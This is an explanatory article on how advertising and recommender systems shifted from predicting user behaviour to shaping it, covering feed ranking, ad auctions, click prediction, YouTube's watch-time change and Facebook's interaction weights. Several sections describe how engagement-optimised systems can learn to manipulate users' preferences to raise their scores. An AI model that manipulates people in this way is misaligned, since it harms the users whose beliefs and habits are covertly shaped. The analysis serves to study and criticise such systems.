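# How advertising and recommender systems drifted from predicting users to shaping them

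## What it means to predict a user and what it means to shape one

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as posts in a social feed, the next video, or products on a shop's front page. According to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies made such systems central to their products only in the 2010s. Online advertising uses closely related software to choose ads.

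Advertising and recommender systems both started with prediction. Given a person and an item, a model estimates the chance that the person will click, watch or buy, and the software puts the most promising items first. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, a recommendation can change what the person does next, and sometimes what the person believes or likes. Shaping a user means causing such a change. From outside, shaping is hard to tell from better prediction, because both appear in a company's records as more clicks.

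### How an ad-funded feed works

The companies behind the largest feeds offer them for free and sell advertising. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, about 98 percent, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and an average of 3.64 billion people used the company's apps each day in September.

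X, formerly Twitter, released new code for its main feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and updated it in May. Using the description X published with the code (X, 2026) and Meta's public accounts of Facebook, an outsider can follow the process from start to finish.

1. The software gathers candidates. On X these are recent posts from accounts the person follows, plus posts from the rest of the network that resemble what the person has responded to before. Filters remove duplicates, stale posts and blocked accounts. Large platforms typically cut the pool to a few hundred items at this stage, because scoring everything would take too long.
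2. A model scores each candidate. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen different responses, from a like or a reply to blocking the author. Facebook's feed uses more than 100 prediction models, according to Meta. For posts from strangers, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, lists predictions of viewing time, shares, screenshots and the chance of joining a group.
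3. The best-scoring posts go on the screen. A further rule marks down repeated posts by one author, and advertisements go in between.
4. The platform logs what the person does. By Narayanan's estimate, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos.
5. Engineers retrain the models on the log. Yesterday's ranking affected the behaviour that tomorrow's model learns from, a cycle that researchers call a feedback loop.
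6. Advertisers pay, usually through an automatic auction, for attention (an appearance on the screen) or for action (a click or a sale).

Scoring requires a target, the quantity that engineers build or train a system to raise. Most targets are measures of engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, viewing time, comments, shares and return visits. Narayanan, who uses the word more narrowly for moment-to-moment actions, explains that a company may care about revenue, user satisfaction or civic goals, but nobody can measure how showing one post to one person at one moment affects them. Companies can measure engagement with every post within seconds, and they use it as a proxy for the larger goals on the theory that an engaged user comes back and sees more advertising.

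Ranking posts by several kinds of engagement takes a formula, and people choose its weights, so the order depends on the weights as much as on the user. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray in which a predicted like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. Expected viewing time adds to the score, and the chance that a post is clickbait counts minus 10. In an invented example that ignores viewing time, a friend's photograph has a 30 percent chance of a like, 2 percent of a comment and 1 percent of a share, which gives 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.46. A political joke has chances of 10, 6 and 4 percent, which gives 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.68. The joke ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to like the photograph. If another model predicts a 5 percent chance that the joke is clickbait, the joke loses 0.5 and drops below the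 photograph.

Companies often settle such choices with an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares a metric between them. If people return to the app more often with the version that gives more weight to shares, the company keeps that version.

### What behaviour reveals about preference

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking for something. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or likes. The shifts at issue here are those that a recommender system's own selections cause.

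Economists often infer preferences from choices, so if someone picks tea over coffee, they conclude that the person prefers tea. A recommender system that trains on clicks relies on the same idea, called revealed preference. Brown shows that one behavior can have several explanations, using the example of a person who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. At least six explanations would leave the same twelve seconds in the log. The person may enjoy such videos and want more, or may have no preference between the two and have stopped only because the second caught their eye. They may think the second video a waste of time and would rather have had the first, or something different from either. They may also have been hate-watching, or have stopped scrolling because a spouse started talking.

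Brown takes the underlying objection from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers cannot recover a person's preferences from choices alone. Someone lighting a cigarette may be enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. The ashamed smoker wants the cigarette but also wants not to want it. Philosophers call wanting not to want something a second-order desire, and Franklin and colleagues call it a meta-preference. They also cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann from 2018 that, without normative assumptions, nobody can work out from behaviour both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it. If a man opens a gambling app every night, the record of his behaviour alone can't show whether he is getting what he wants or failing to resist it.

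A stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked, is also imperfect evidence. It can vary with the wording of the question, and people do not always answer honestly. Facebook combines stated preferences with evidence from behavior. It surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile. Meta concedes that no single prediction perfectly measures a post's value.

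Better inference would not settle the matter, because behaviour also produces preferences. In the framework of Franklin and colleagues, behaviour and preferences affect each other, and a person's surroundings and abilities affect both. Suppose someone watches a baking video because it was at the top of the feed, tries the recipe, gets better at it and comes to like baking, since people on average prefer activities that come easily to them. A model that now predicts an interest in baking will be right, but its accuracy is no evidence of where the interest came from.

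### Three kinds of shaping

Some influence is a side effect of recommending anything, because every list puts something first. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) notes from earlier research that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when the recommendations are random. A viewer might pick a Korean drama because it was at the top of the list, and then develop a taste for Korean drama. If the software counts only that first pick, its score is the same whether or not the taste develops. Such influence can be welcome. Brown recounts that Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian or bisexual characters.

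A system can also raise its score by influencing its users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a long video series. A system optimized for engagement may score higher by nudging people to watch the first episodes, because people who have already put hours into a series tend to keep watching whether or not they still enjoy it. The later viewing time then results from a change in the viewer. No engineer has to intend this, since a system optimized for higher scores can learn the strategy from data. It could also raise its score by making people more predictable, because it is easier to find items that a predictable person will click on.

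Advertisers buy influence as a product. A shoe company pays to show running shoes to someone who had no plan to buy any, in the hope that they will. Brown discusses a leaked Facebook strategy document in which the company said it could work out from posts and pictures when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or a "failure". Advertisers could then target those moments, hoping that insecurity would lead to clicks. The passage is evidence that Facebook could detect moods, but not that any advertiser paid to target them.

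A single feed can shape people in all these ways in one evening. The distinction still matters for deciding whether the advertiser's order, the target, or only an item's position on the screen would have to change.

### When influence is manipulation

Researchers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. At one extreme, some count any significant change in preference as manipulation. Others require that the influence be intentional and covert and that it exploit weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Carroll and colleagues sort the proposals by four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

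A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would raise its reward, or lower its loss, in training. Researchers look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram. Let *a* be the posts a system shows, *s* the person's state (mood, beliefs, tastes) and *r* the reward. If a path runs from *a* through *s* to *r*, the system can raise its reward by changing the person's state, and so has an incentive to do so. In a feed, today's posts might change tomorrow's tastes and therefore tomorrow's clicks, but this creates an incentive only if tomorrow's clicks count towards the reward. Even then, the system may never learn to influence the person, because it has too little data or capacity or because training finds another way to score well.

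The intent criterion is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues take no position on machine minds; by intent they mean that a system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. One possible test is to change the effect of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. A recommender that switched tactics to keep influencing a user would look like a planner. There is no consensus on how to measure intent, but a definition without it is too broad, because it would count a system as manipulative for one harmful selection made at random while exploring.

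Manipulation is covert, unlike persuasion and coercion. A person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. What the person must know is less clear. A user may know that software ranks their feed but not what it optimizes for, and even the engineers do not fully understand what their models have learned. Asking users whether a system changed them does not help much, because being asked makes them more likely to say yes.

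The usual test for harm is whether the person would have been better off, on balance, without the action. Comparing people with their earlier selves is a poor test, because people change anyway and some changes are good, as when a news feed informs a reader. Some researchers therefore estimate "natural shifts", the changes a person would have gone through with no recommender. But "no recommender" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and the conclusion can depend on which of these the researcher picks.

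Teaching is hard to classify under nearly all of these definitions. Software that learns by trial and reward which maths exercise to set next has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. Persuasion is hard to classify too. Graphic warnings about smoking appeal to the emotions and may add no information, yet Carroll and colleagues do not find them clearly manipulative.

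Franklin and colleagues respond by separating permissible preference change from manipulation, and they give weight to people's preferences about how their preferences form. A person may be glad to acquire a taste through practice but object to acquiring it through a process they never noticed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead limits the size and speed of preference change. It compares a person's expected preferences under a given system with those under a baseline system, then caps both the total divergence and the largest single step. This makes the idea measurable, but a cap on size alone would restrict an excellent tutor as much as a gambling app, and using a baseline brings back the problem of natural shifts.

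For feeds and advertising, a workable definition of shaping is influence that a system has an incentive to exert and that is either covert or against the person's interest. This definition does not depend on intent, which outsiders can rarely test. It also excludes the maths tutor, provided that the pupils know what the software is for and benefit from it.

### Three questions for any mechanism

Whether a change is harmful is partly a dispute about values. Whether a system gains from changing people, and whether it has done so, are questions of fact, and they come apart:

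1. Does the system score better if the user changes?
2. Can training or testing find that gain?
3. Is there evidence that it did?

In the video series example, the system gains from the viewer's reluctance to quit if its target includes later viewing time. If the model counts only the next click, training does not favour the first episode of a long series over an equally clickable short clip. Engineers may still capture that gain by testing a version that favours series and keeping it because total viewing went up. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning can push even systems with short-term targets towards long-term manipulation in this way.

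However, tests can miss some effects. Narayanan reports that Facebook found sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a short test would have led the company to choose the wrong version. Even a long test can miss effects that spread from one user to another, because the comparison is based on the assumption that each user behaves independently.

It is hardest to show that the gain came from a change in people. A rise in viewing among people who received the series-heavy version could mean that the system had trapped them or had found them something they liked. Telling these apart takes further measurements, such as whether viewers still enjoy the later episodes or approve of the change in their habits. Outsiders seldom have the access needed to do this. Carroll and colleagues complained in 2023 that Twitter had published code without the trained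 weights of its models. The May 2026 release from X does include a small pre-trained version of the ranking model, but this is only enough to run the pipeline, not to audit what users receive. The platforms could make the comparison themselves, but a company that found manipulation in its own product would have good commercial reasons not to publish the result.

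## Predicting clicks and selling them by auction

Search advertising is the simplest case for the three questions, because the system predicts only clicks, and advertisers pay for each click. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) traces the online market back to 1994, when websites sold ads by the impression, or single showing to one person. Advertisers negotiated a flat fee for a fixed number of impressions, and the minimum contract was typically a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 the search company GoTo (later Overture, now part of Yahoo) let advertisers bid on keywords and charged them only when someone clicked. A travel agent could bid on the word "Hawaii" and pay only for visits from people who had just searched for it.

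Charging by the click moved the risk of an ad being ignored from the advertiser to the search engine. A website that charges by the impression is paid even if everyone ignores the ad, whereas a search engine that charges by the click gets nothing and has used up the space. To choose between two ads, the search engine has to estimate how often people will click on each. Ling, Deng and colleagues wrote in *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads* that even a 0.1 percent improvement in accuracy would add hundreds of millions of dollars to earnings.

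### How the auction works

GoTo's original auction ranked ads by bid and charged advertisers what they had bid, which made prices unstable. Edelman and colleagues give an example with two spaces and three advertisers, where the third will pay at most $2.00 a click. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a space, the first bids $2.02 to get the better one, the second answers with $2.03, and so on. This gave an advantage to advertisers with the fastest bidding software. In February 2002 Google introduced what economists call a generalized second-price auction, which charges each advertiser only the minimum needed to keep its position, so an advertiser gains nothing by lowering a winning bid to just above the next one.

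Google also multiplied each bid by a quality score, which at first was simply the predicted click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click. Yahoo still ranked ads by bid alone in 2006. Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, sets out the rule. If *b* is an ad's bid per click and *e* its predicted click-through rate, the search engine ranks ads by *b* × *e*. The ad in position *s* then pays, for each click,

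*p*ₛ = *b*ₛ₊₁ × *e*ₛ₊₁ / *e*ₛ

which is the lowest price that keeps it ahead of the ad below.

Suppose two ads compete for one space. Ad A bids $2.00 a click and has a predicted click rate of 1 percent, so its score is 2 cents per showing. Ad B bids $0.50 and has a predicted rate of 5 percent, so its score is 2.5 cents and it wins. B needs a score of 2 cents to stay ahead, so it pays 0.02 / 0.05 = $0.40 a click, and the search engine can expect 2 cents per showing. If the engine had ranked ads by bid alone and charged the winner the second-highest bid, A would have won at $0.50 a click and brought in an expected half a cent per showing.

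Google has since added to the formula. According to its current definition in *Ad Rank*, an ad's position depends on the bid, the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, the competition, and the context of the search, such as the person's location and device. Ads must also meet a minimum score. *VCG in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2013) reports that Facebook instead used the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each advertiser pays the value the others lose because it takes part, and the best strategy is to bid one's true value. With a single ad space, the two rules give the same price. A loses a showing worth 2 cents because of B, so B again pays $0.40 a click.

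### How the model estimates a click

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system Google then used for search ads. The model made many billions of predictions a day, one for each ad whose keywords matched a query.

The inputs, or features, come from the query, the text of the ad and other data about the ad. One feature might record that the query contains the word "running", another that the ad contains the word "sale". A model can have billions of features, but only a few hundred apply each time an ad is shown, which is why engineers call the data sparse. In some of Google's models, half the features appeared only once in billions of training examples.

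The model is a logistic regression. Each feature has a weight, which the system learns from past clicks. To make a prediction, the model adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the sum, *z*, into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

In an invented example, a starting weight of −4.6 alone gives a click probability of 1.0 percent. If the word "running" in the query adds 1.1 and the word "shoes" in the ad adds 0.5, the sum is −3.0 and the probability rises to 4.7 percent.

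After each showing, the system records whether the user clicked (*y* = 1) or not (*y* = 0) and adjusts every weight it used by a learning rate times (*y* − *p*). With a learning rate of 0.1, a click raises each of the three weights in the example by 0.095, and the estimate for the next identical case rises to 6.2 percent. A showing without a click lowers each weight by only 0.005, so about twenty ignored showings cancel out one click, and the estimate stays near 4.7 percent if that is how often people really click. Engineers call this online learning because the model learns from a stream of examples and needs to process each one only once.

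A single learning rate suits some features badly. In a talk on the paper, McMahan and colleagues compared a million American queries in English with a hundred Icelandic ones. A rate low enough for the American data would barely change the Icelandic weights, while a higher one would make the American estimates fluctuate wildly. Giving every feature its own rate cut Google's ranking error by 11.2 percent, in a setting where a 1 percent reduction was considered large. This error is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen ignored ad above a randomly chosen clicked one. Another method, FTRL-Proximal, saved memory by setting the weights of uninformative features to exactly zero. Leaving out rare features was simpler but needed about three times as many weights for the same accuracy.

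A model can rank ads correctly by click rate and still be unfit for an auction, because the size of each estimate affects who wins and what they pay. The predictions must also be calibrated, which means that users should click on about 5 percent of the showings given a predicted rate of 5 percent. Suppose the model predicts a rate of 1.5 percent for ad A when the true rate is 1 percent. A's score rises to 3 cents, so it beats B, and its advertiser pays 0.025 / 0.015 = $1.67 a click. Since only 1 percent of users click, the search engine earns 1.7 cents per showing instead of 2, and users see an ad that they are one-fifth as likely to click on.

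Google's engineers corrected such errors in a separate step after the model. They compared predicted and observed rates in different slices of the data, then fitted a curve to map each predicted rate *p* to a corrected one, such as *γp*^*κ*, with *γ* and *κ* estimated from the data. McMahan and colleagues note that this correction has no theoretical guarantee without strong further assumptions, because of the feedback loop between predictions and clicks.

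Facebook had to predict clicks without a search query. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*, a 2014 paper by the company's researchers, describes a system for more than 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers. A logistic regression only adds weights, so it misses cases in which two features matter together but not separately, unless someone builds a feature for the combination. Facebook's model first used decision trees to sort each showing of an ad into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests, then used those groups as inputs to the regression. The two methods together did over 3 percent better than either alone. The choice of features mattered even more, and by far the most useful ones recorded the user's past behaviour or the ad's past performance.

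The large platforms now use deep neural networks. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025) describes Google ad models that turn each word or category into a list of learned numbers and pass these lists through several further layers. More recently, those layers have included transformers, the design behind chatbots. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a transformer that processes thousands of a person's past clicks, views and purchases in advance and stores a summary. When the person opens the app, a faster model combines this summary with each candidate ad. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ivanova and Kuzin (2026) report that the Russian company Yandex splits the work in a similar way, and that this raised search-ad revenue by 2.26 percent in A/B tests. LinkedIn also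 uses a transformer, according to Pardoe and Daftary (2026) in *CADET*. Meta (2026) says that its newest system for Instagram ads can run models of about a trillion parameters, or learned numbers, in under a second, and that it raised the click-through rate by 5 percent among the users it targeted.

The standard for a good model has changed much less. Meta still evaluates these networks by normalized entropy, which compares a model's prediction error with the error from always predicting the average click rate.

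### Does paying per click align everyone's interests?

In the same 2013 talk, McMahan and colleagues argued that search ads "align incentives". The search engine earns money only when a user clicks, so it wants to show relevant ads, which are the only ones the user wants to see. The advertiser pays only for people interested enough to visit. Advertisers seem to profit. Varian, who worked for both Google and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated from a sample of auctions that clicks were worth 2 to 2.3 times what advertisers paid for them. He assumed that advertisers know what a click is worth to them and bid accordingly.

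The argument is strongest for a search such as "flights to Hawaii". The person wanted a flight before any ad appeared, and a click is decent evidence that the ad matched the want. On the first section's questions, a search-ad system of this kind has little to gain from changing the user, and its training is poorly suited to finding what gain there is. The training penalises inaccurate predictions and doesn't reward clicks as such. More predictable users would make any model look more accurate, but McMahan and colleagues compare models only on exactly the same data, so making users easier to predict gives a model no advantage in that comparison. The auction does favour clicks, but only by choosing among the ads on offer for that search.

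Even in search, however, the interests only partly coincide, because the auction maximises expected revenue, and relevance is only one factor in that. If a third advertiser bids $3.00 with a click-through rate of 1 percent, its score of 3 cents beats ad B, although users are five times as likely to click on B. Interests also conflict over the number of ads. According to a presentation on search advertising from the American Antitrust Institute (2018), users benefit at first when a search engine raises the minimum price for an ad, because better unpaid results replace weak ads. If the price keeps rising, users eventually lose out, as it also removes ads that were better than the unpaid results. The best minimum price for users differs from the best one for advertisers and from the one that brings in the most revenue.

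Misleading ads are a harder problem, because although advertisers pay for every click, the second-price auction largely cancels the cost of attracting people who will never buy. Suppose ad B adds a false promise of free shoes, and its click-through rate rises from 5 to 8 percent. Once the model has learned the new rate, B's price falls from $0.40 to $0.25 a click. B still pays 2 cents per showing, because that is A's score, so the extra visitors cost nothing. The advertiser loses nothing if none of them buys, and profits if a few do. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, lower-quality ads face a higher minimum score, but this counters misleading ads only as far as Google can recognise the deception.

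The basic model can't identify clicks that people regret, because it records an accidental tap and a welcome find alike as *y* = 1. Varian suggests that users who have bad experiences with ads will click on fewer of them later, which gives a search engine a reason to consider quality as well. But those lost clicks come later and are spread over many ads, while the revenue from the original click is immediate.

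The argument is much weaker for a feed. A person who opens Instagram to look at a friend's photographs has not searched for a product, so there is no query to judge an ad's relevance against. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta scores ads by the bid, the likelihood that the user will engage, and the ad's quality and relevance. A high likelihood of engagement could mean that the person already wanted running shoes, or that the ad is good at making people want them. The platform earns the same either way. The ranking model does not have to create wants itself, because advertisers write ads to do that and the auction gives more space to the ads that get a response.

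### From clicks to purchases

Most advertisers want customers, and a click is only a step towards one. By 2006, Edelman and colleagues note, Amazon was already paying other websites a percentage of what the customers they sent spent there. Ad platforms now sell results as well. According to Meta's *Bidding*, a guide for advertisers updated in December 2025, an advertiser can pay for impressions, clicks or actions, and can specify which events count as a conversion. A conversion is whatever the advertiser wants the person to do, such as buying something or signing up.

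When advertisers bid per conversion, the system must also predict how likely a click is to lead to one. *ML-DCN* (2026), a paper about Pinterest's ad system, names both the click-through rate and the conversion rate as key quantities for its ranking models. In a simple version of the auction, an ad's score is the bid per conversion multiplied by the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to a conversion. Suppose two shoe shops each bid $20 per sale. The first has a plain ad with a click-through rate of 2 percent, and 3 percent of its visitors buy, so its score is $20 × 0.02 × 0.03 = $0.012, or 1.2 cents. The second has a sensational ad with a click-through rate of 5 percent, but only 0.5 percent of its visitors buy, so its score is 0.5 cents. The plain ad wins, although the sensational ad would have won if the shops had made equal bids per click.

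Conversion prediction therefore removes some of the reward for empty clicks, but conversions are scarce. Even the plain ad leads to a sale in only 6 of every 10,000 showings. Meta (2025) lists this scarcity among the main difficulties in building its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), a large model that passes what it has learned to hundreds of smaller ones. To get more evidence about each person, Meta trains GEM on responses to ordinary posts as well as ads, and uses behaviour on Instagram to improve predictions on Facebook. Meta credits GEM with 5 percent more ad conversions on Instagram and 3 percent more on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025.

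Predicting purchases also requires tracking people beyond the platform. A search engine or social network can record a click because it happens on its own page, but a sale usually happens on the shop's website. The shop therefore typically installs code from the ad company. When someone buys, the code reports the sale with an identifier, such as a cookie stored in the person's browser, and the ad company looks for a match among the people who saw or clicked on the ad. In the cookie notice on its engineering site, Meta asks visitors to allow the collection of information "on and off Facebook", partly to tailor and measure ads. Advertisers use the resulting records to see what their ad spending produced. The records also become training data, and purchases are among the events in the long histories that Meta's newest models process.

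A purchase is better evidence than a click that someone wants a product, but people also regret purchases, and the basic score counts a regretted sale the same as any other. A sale that follows an ad also doesn't prove that the ad caused it. If someone sees an ad for shoes they were already about to buy, the purchase still counts as a conversion, and a model that predicts conversions well will tend to select such people. An advertiser who wants to pay only for sales the ad caused needs an estimate of uplift, the difference the ad makes to the chance of a sale.

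## How the target moved from clicks to watch time and interactions

Clicks caused trouble for feeds and video sites as well as for advertisers. A click shows that a title or thumbnail attracted someone, but not what the person thought of the video. Advertisers could switch to paying for purchases, but a free video site has no purchases to count, so its engineers needed another measure of behaviour as the target. YouTube chose viewing time in 2012, and Facebook chose comments, reactions and shares in 2018. Both companies presented the change as good for users and also had commercial reasons for it.

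### YouTube: from views to watch time

Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendation software in early 2011. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the team was using machine learning to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. Then the engineers noticed that people were moving from video to video without finishing any. Someone who searched for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the punch. If the frustrated searcher tried several more videos, each one added to the clicks the team was trying to maximize.

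On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what to recommend. In an invented example, 1,000 people see the thumbnails of two videos, one misleading and one with real footage. The misleading video gets 100 clicks, but viewers leave after 20 seconds, for a total of about 33 minutes of viewing. The real footage gets 50 clicks and viewers stay for four minutes, for a total of 200 minutes. Ranking by watch time instead of clicks would therefore put the real footage first.

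Daily views fell by about 20 percent in one day, but the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. Some creators lost much of their income. Goodrow remembered a call from one who had quit a job to make videos, which Goodrow considered misleading, and now expected to miss mortgage payments.

In a blog post that year called "Why We Focus on Watch Time", YouTube explained that ranking by views had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave thumbnails of cleavage as an example. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with the videos. It also wanted to grow. People were watching over 4 billion hours a month on YouTube, but the average household still spent several hours a day watching television. More viewing meant more revenue for creators and YouTube because, as Goodrow told Business Insider, a longer visit leaves room for more ads. The change helped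 both the viewer who wanted to see the fight and the company that sold the ads, but their interests align only while people keep watching because they like what they see.

YouTube wrote that the new target was meant to increase viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Some creators had started making shorter videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of each one. YouTube told them this wouldn't help, because it was optimizing for how much each video lengthened a viewer's session on the site. It warned others, who were making longer videos, that viewers might get bored and leave.

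As in the earlier example of the long video series, counting later views meant that YouTube's system could score better by making people reluctant to stop. It could also score better by helping them find what they came for.

In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow announced that people were now watching a billion hours of YouTube a day, more than seven times the 2012 figure and a milestone the engineers had worked towards for years. Goodrow said the number represented people's enjoyment, though it measures the time they spent watching. YouTube had large ambitions for that time. In 2015, Goodrow said the company believed there were 100 hours of YouTube that every person on earth would love to watch.

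### Facebook: from time to interactions

Facebook instead gave up some viewing time to encourage interaction. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product managers to focus on helping people interact more with friends and family rather than on helping them find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

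Facebook also worried internally that users might leave altogether if they kept posting and interacting less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal investigation of leaked documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. A data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why", though they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts by ordinary people. One employee told colleagues in a training video that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn people into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

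The ranking may have contributed to the decline. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an employee's May 2018 presentation on whether ranking was good. The employee argued that a good ranking model hides posts from people a user finds dull, so adding them as friends has no downside. Users then collect friends they don't much care about, the employee said, and share fewer personal things with this larger audience. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. The same employee noted that usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook switched ranking off, so returning to a chronological feed would have reduced usage.

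Facebook earned nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so a drop in activity also cost it money. As Cameron and colleagues point out, the company had warned investors for years that a fall in engagement could seriously harm its revenue.

Facebook called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text, was worth 5. A significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers to these points, depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

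Suppose 1,000 people see a photograph of a new baby and 100 of them like it, which earns it 100 points. Another 1,000 people see a post that insults a politician. It gets 20 likes (1 point each), 10 angry reactions (5 points each) and 5 significant comments (30 points each), for a total of 220 points. The post scores higher with 35 responses than the photograph does with 100, and its comments earn the same points whether they are kind or furious.

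A feed ranks posts by predicted responses, so the general formula is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the predicted probability that this user takes the first action on this post, *w*₁ is the weight of that action, and so on for all *n* actions. For quantities such as viewing time, the expected number of seconds replaces the probability. In the example, the photograph scores 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 for an average viewer and the insult scores 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.22.

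In tests in August 2018, the change was working as Facebook had hoped. People spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Facebook was willing to give up some of users' time to keep them coming back, so the revenue incentive is broader than increasing time spent in the short term. In repeated surveys that summer, however, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. They did find posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but Facebook's researchers concluded that the harm from the weight on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

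### How publishers and parties adapted

Publishers noticed the new weights quickly. The measurement company Comscore found that traffic fell 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 12 percent at ABC News and 46 percent at Breitbart in the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to a Facebook official that the most divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that the staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

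Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two of its researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative. The team attributed the shift to the change in ranking. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed policy positions to suit the platform.

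These accounts have weaknesses. BuzzFeed wanted to regain lost traffic, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has good reason to blame Facebook's software. The Polish figure is a party's own estimate, and the documents do not name the party. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a finding by the risk-protection company Constella Intelligence that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent over 15 months. But those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused much of the rise on their own. The parties' accounts are more credible because several parties, in different countries, described the same pressure, and it is the kind of pressure the points were likely to create.

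If the accounts are right, the people who changed were the ones writing the posts. Social media managers could discover that angry posts reached more people by trying a harsh post, checking its reach, and writing another, even if no ranking model had learned this. The change also affected people who had never commented on anything, because a feed can only show posts that exist.

### The fixes Facebook adopted and refused

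Facebook's data scientists described the effect on politics and news as unhealthy, and a later memo called it "an increasing liability". They blamed reshares in particular, which they found contained far more misinformation, toxicity and violence than other posts. In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Others focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares, whom the viewer might not know, seemed likely to comment or share.

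Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for posts about politics and health cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend it to other subjects. According to her memo about the meeting, he was open to a test but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts in 2021, more than a year later. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that the disadvantages of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. He also said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, which is why Facebook had a team to deal with it.

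*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017. An employee had asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company's data scientists had confirmed by 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook was slow to lower the weights. It cut the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. A 2019 proposal to reduce the weight of reactions failed at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, though Facebook later lowered them to one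 and a half likes.

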